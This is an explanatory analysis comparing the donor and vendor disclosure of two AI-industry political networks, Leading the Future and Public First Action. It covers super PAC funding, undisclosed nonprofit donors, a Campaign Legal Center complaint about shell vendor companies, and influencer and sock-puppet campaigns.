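Early in 2026, Leading the Future announced that it and associated organisations had raised more than $125 million "in commitments", according to a Fox News story carried by the radio station WFMD. Commitments can include money that donors have promised but not yet paid, and the associated organisations include the nonprofit. By April, the network was claiming more than $140 million.

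Leading the Future does not buy election advertisements itself. Transformer's tracker shows that it gave its affiliates Think Big and American Mission $5 million each on 15 December 2025 and another $5 million each on 24 February 2026. It gave each another $10 million between April and June. The affiliates also had a few other donors. The investor Ron Conway gave Think Big $500,000, and Lonsdale Enterprises, which appears to belong to the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, gave American Mission $250,000.

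A reader who finds Leading the Future on Think Big's donor list can look up Leading the Future's own donors in its report. That isn't possible for most of the money behind Jobs and Democracy PAC. Citation Needed argues that moving money through several committees obscures its original source, and readers do have to look in two places to find it.

### Build American AI's money

Leading the Future set up Build American AI in October 2025 to run advertisements promoting the industry's legislative agenda, as Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported. Transformer acknowledged in April 2026 that Build American AI "almost certainly" had undisclosed donors, but wrote that it was not Leading the Future's main tool for influencing elections.

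The network's own figures support the suspicion about donors. The super PAC had given Build American AI only $500,000 by the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. Yet Leading the Future said it and its associated organisations had more than $70 million in cash at the start of 2026. The main super PAC held $39.3 million of that, and Think Big and American Mission had received less than $11 million between them. If the claim was accurate, another group held the remaining $20 million or so, or more, and that group was most likely Build American AI.

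The nonprofit had about $50 million in cash by 31 August 2026, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). At most $9 million of this could have come from Leading the Future. The super PAC had paid out $52 million by the autumn, of which $40 million went to Think Big and American Mission and $3 million went to a Florida committee. The nonprofit has not named the sources of the rest of its cash, which is at least $41 million.

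That is more than the $24.3 million Public First Action had passed to its super PACs by the end of September. But the two sums are not equivalent, because Build American AI was holding its money and had announced that it would spend it on a campaign for data centres, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Transformer accepted that donors to this kind of issue advocacy could arguably stay private, but considered the secrecy a serious problem once the nonprofit starts to fund a super PAC.

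### Whether Public First Action was still the only one

In April, Public First Action was the only AI-focused nonprofit that Transformer found giving money to super PACs. Build American AI moved toward doing the same on 31 August, when it announced its own super PAC, Building the Future. Sludge's *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (2026) reports that the super PAC would support state and federal candidates.

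Building the Future had reported no spending by the end of September. By 1 December it had spent $2.51 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina and Lindsey Graham's sister. Transformer's tracker did not yet show where the money came from, because it covered receipts only through 30 September.

Build American AI is the most likely source of the committee's money, since it launched the committee and had the cash, but Leading the Future or a wealthy individual could also have paid. If Build American AI paid, Public First Action is no longer the only nonprofit funding election work with money from undisclosed donors, and Transformer's criticism applies to both networks. Build American AI's contributions could also grow considerably, even if it keeps its election work below half of its spending.

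Transformer had expected the next such nonprofit to be Innovation Council Action. The White House adviser David Sacks endorsed the group, which said it would spend $100 million promoting President Trump's AI agenda. Nearly three months after the announcement, Transformer could find no election spending by the group and no donations to any federal PAC. On 29 April one of its directors had filed to dissolve the nonprofit and cancelled the filing 11 minutes later. The next day he filed to close a PAC with a similar name and the same website.

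A spokesperson replied that reports of the group's planned spending were still accurate and had never involved that PAC. Innovation Council Action does not appear to have funded a super PAC since then. Public First Action was therefore probably still the only AI-focused nonprofit funding one at the end of September, but another may well have done so by election day.

### OpenAI's disputed role

Leading the Future's reports name Greg Brockman and list OpenAI as his employer, but OpenAI is not among the donors. The company says the Brockmans gave in a "personal capacity". In a post on 1 June, it said it did not direct the super PAC or have any view into its operations.

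Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, had described the relationship differently. He told Transformer in a text message on 3 May that "four separate entities", including OpenAI, funded him for the project. He later wrote that the corporate funders "all have a say" but dealt directly with Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, who ran Leading the Future, which in turn funded his group.

Leading the Future's spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, denied that the super PAC or any affiliated group had ever received money from OpenAI, and said that Moffatt and Vlasto made all the decisions. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it.

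Leamer may have used company names to mean the rich people who work at them. He said his money came through Leading the Future, so by "OpenAI" he could have meant the Brockmans' $25 million. In that case, OpenAI's denial would be accurate even if some of the Brockmans' money reached Build American AI through the super PAC. But the super PAC provided only a small part of the nonprofit's funds, and without a list of the other donors, outsiders can't check whether an AI company was among them.

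OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, was one of several people who advised on setting up the super PACs and Build American AI. People in AI policy circles believe he chose Vlasto as co-leader, and neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked. OpenAI says Lehane was consulted at the start and is not currently involved.

The network's positions later moved in the same direction as OpenAI's. Build American AI endorsed an Illinois AI safety bill after OpenAI did, and Leading the Future supported New York's RAISE Act despite having spent millions against its sponsor, Alex Bores. A group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed both bills, so the network was not simply following its largest donor. The shift is weak evidence of OpenAI's influence, because strategists who saw that voters wanted regulation might have made the same change without prompting.

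### Perplexity's gift

Perplexity is a government contractor, and contractors may not give to super PACs. The $100,000 came from Perplex AI, which Transformer describes as "a technically separate entity". The FEC has allowed companies related to a contractor to contribute if they are genuinely separate and use their own money, so the gift may have been lawful, but the public record does not show whether Perplex AI met those conditions.

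The gift did little harm to disclosure, because the name on the report is close enough to Perplexity's for most readers to guess the connection, and the money was barely 0.1% of what the super PAC raised. But it does show that readers of a complete donor list may still have to work out who a donor is.

### Payments to two new companies

Super PACs have to report whom they pay as well as who funds them. In a complaint to the FEC on 5 May, Campaign Legal Center (2026) alleged that Think Big and American Mission had broken this rule. Think Big reported paying about $6.5 million, or 96.8 percent of its spending, to Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission reported paying about $4.1 million, or 94.4 percent, to Summit Ridge Media Group.

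Both companies were formed in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and use mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. Neither has a website, and Campaign Legal Center found no clients for either outside the Leading the Future network. Yet between them they supposedly provided polling, research, television advertisements, text messages and several kinds of consulting, and they also received payments for bank fees. The complaint argues that other firms must have done the work and that the two companies existed to keep those firms' names out of the reports.

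A committee does not normally have to list its vendors' suppliers. The FEC explained why in a 1983 opinion involving Walter Mondale's campaign. The vendor in that case was separate from the campaign, negotiated its contract at arm's length and expected to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center says Lantern and Summit Ridge meet none of these three conditions.

Voters may care less about vendors than about donors, but vendors' names can matter. Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in Louisiana in 1996, paid for phone calls through his media firm to avoid being associated with the company making them, which had links to the white supremacist David Duke. Vendors' names can also reveal illegal coordination, for example when the same firm works for a candidate and a supposedly independent super PAC.

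The complaint has a reasonable chance on the facts, but its evidence is circumstantial. Campaign Legal Center did not know who ran the two companies or whom they had paid. A new firm with one client might be managing a campaign and hiring specialists for each part. The law is also not fully settled. In an earlier case involving MAGA PAC, three commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint, reasoning that a committee must name the final recipient only if the first recipient is a mere conduit. Campaign Legal Center was still challenging that dismissal in court when it filed the new complaint.

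The FEC could not act on the new complaint while it lacked a quorum, and the payments continued. By late October the network had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of an analysis by The Intercept. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

A reader can therefore learn who funded Think Big without learning who made its advertisements. This doesn't contradict Transformer's claim, which was about donors.

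### Influencers and anonymous accounts

Build American AI also paid for messages that, unlike a super PAC's advertisements, did not name their sponsor. Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering social media influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) reproduces parts of Lorenz's investigation. The group campaigns against the network, and its headline goes further than the evidence, since OpenAI denies funding the network.

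Build American AI supplied sample lines in which a worried parent fears that China could get "personal data from me and my kids". Two influencers who post about family life, one with 412,000 Instagram followers, published videos about the importance of American AI. They labelled the videos as advertisements but did not say who was paying.

According to Transformer, the agency running the campaign told Lorenz that it reported directly to Vlasto, one of the super PAC's leaders.

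In June, Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors was behind several anonymous accounts on X. Lorenz and the Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies, had exposed the accounts as sock puppets, which pose as independent people. The admission came days after OpenAI wrote that groups involved in AI policy should not use tactics that create a false impression of public support.

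These messages were mostly about AI policy and did not ask anyone to vote for a candidate, so they fall outside the election spending that Transformer was comparing. However, they were less open than anything in Public First Action's advertising, because the influencers' videos gave viewers no sponsor's name to look up. Someone who saw a Jobs and Democracy PAC advertisement could look up the sponsor and at least find Public First Action.

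### The two networks compared

| | Public First's network | Leading the Future's network |
|---|---|---|
| Donors to the super PACs | About 82 percent of the money came through a nonprofit that does not name its donors | Named donors gave almost all the money in the main super PAC, but the funder of Building the Future was not yet visible on 1 December |
| Donors to the nonprofit | Not published, though Anthropic announced gifts of $40 million | Not published, though the super PAC reported giving $500,000 in 2025 |
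| Payments to vendors | No known complaint about hidden vendors | Nearly all of two super PACs' early spending went to two new companies, and a complaint is undecided |
| Link to AI companies | Anthropic gave openly to the nonprofit, and its staff gave to the super PACs | OpenAI's president gave openly to the super PAC, but Leamer and OpenAI disagree about the company's role |
| Timing of disclosure | Several large gifts, and the $2 million for Latino Victory Fund, became public after the primaries they helped to pay for | The main donors were public by January 2026, before the first primaries |

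Transformer was right about the super PACs' donors, and the difference in disclosure is large. Before the primary, a voter in New York could find out that Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans were behind the advertisements against Bores, but not who had given most of the money for the advertisements supporting him. Building the Future may narrow that difference, though it has so far spent little compared with the rest of the network.

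Neither nonprofit is open about its donors. The public knows more about Public First Action's funding, but mainly because Anthropic chose to announce its gifts. Leading the Future's network looks less open about its vendors, even if the FEC finds that it followed the law, because the public can learn almost nothing from two mailbox addresses about who did the work.

Public First's links to AI companies are clearer than Leading the Future's. Anthropic was slow to explain the restriction on its first gift, but nobody disputes that it gave the money, while there is disagreement about whether OpenAI gave anything. Leading the Future's donors were known sooner, partly because the largest ones gave early and journalists named them at the launch. The exception is its influencer campaign, whose sponsor became known only when a reporter investigated.

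Public First Action can fairly mention Build American AI when Leading the Future's supporters accuse it of secrecy. That might show that the critics are inconsistent, but it doesn't tell voters who paid for Public First's advertisements. Public First Action also wasn't copying its rival, since it sent $5.5 million to its super PACs in February, months before Build American AI announced a super PAC of its own. If Build American AI has since begun to fund Building the Future with anonymous money, Public First Action's example does not excuse that either.
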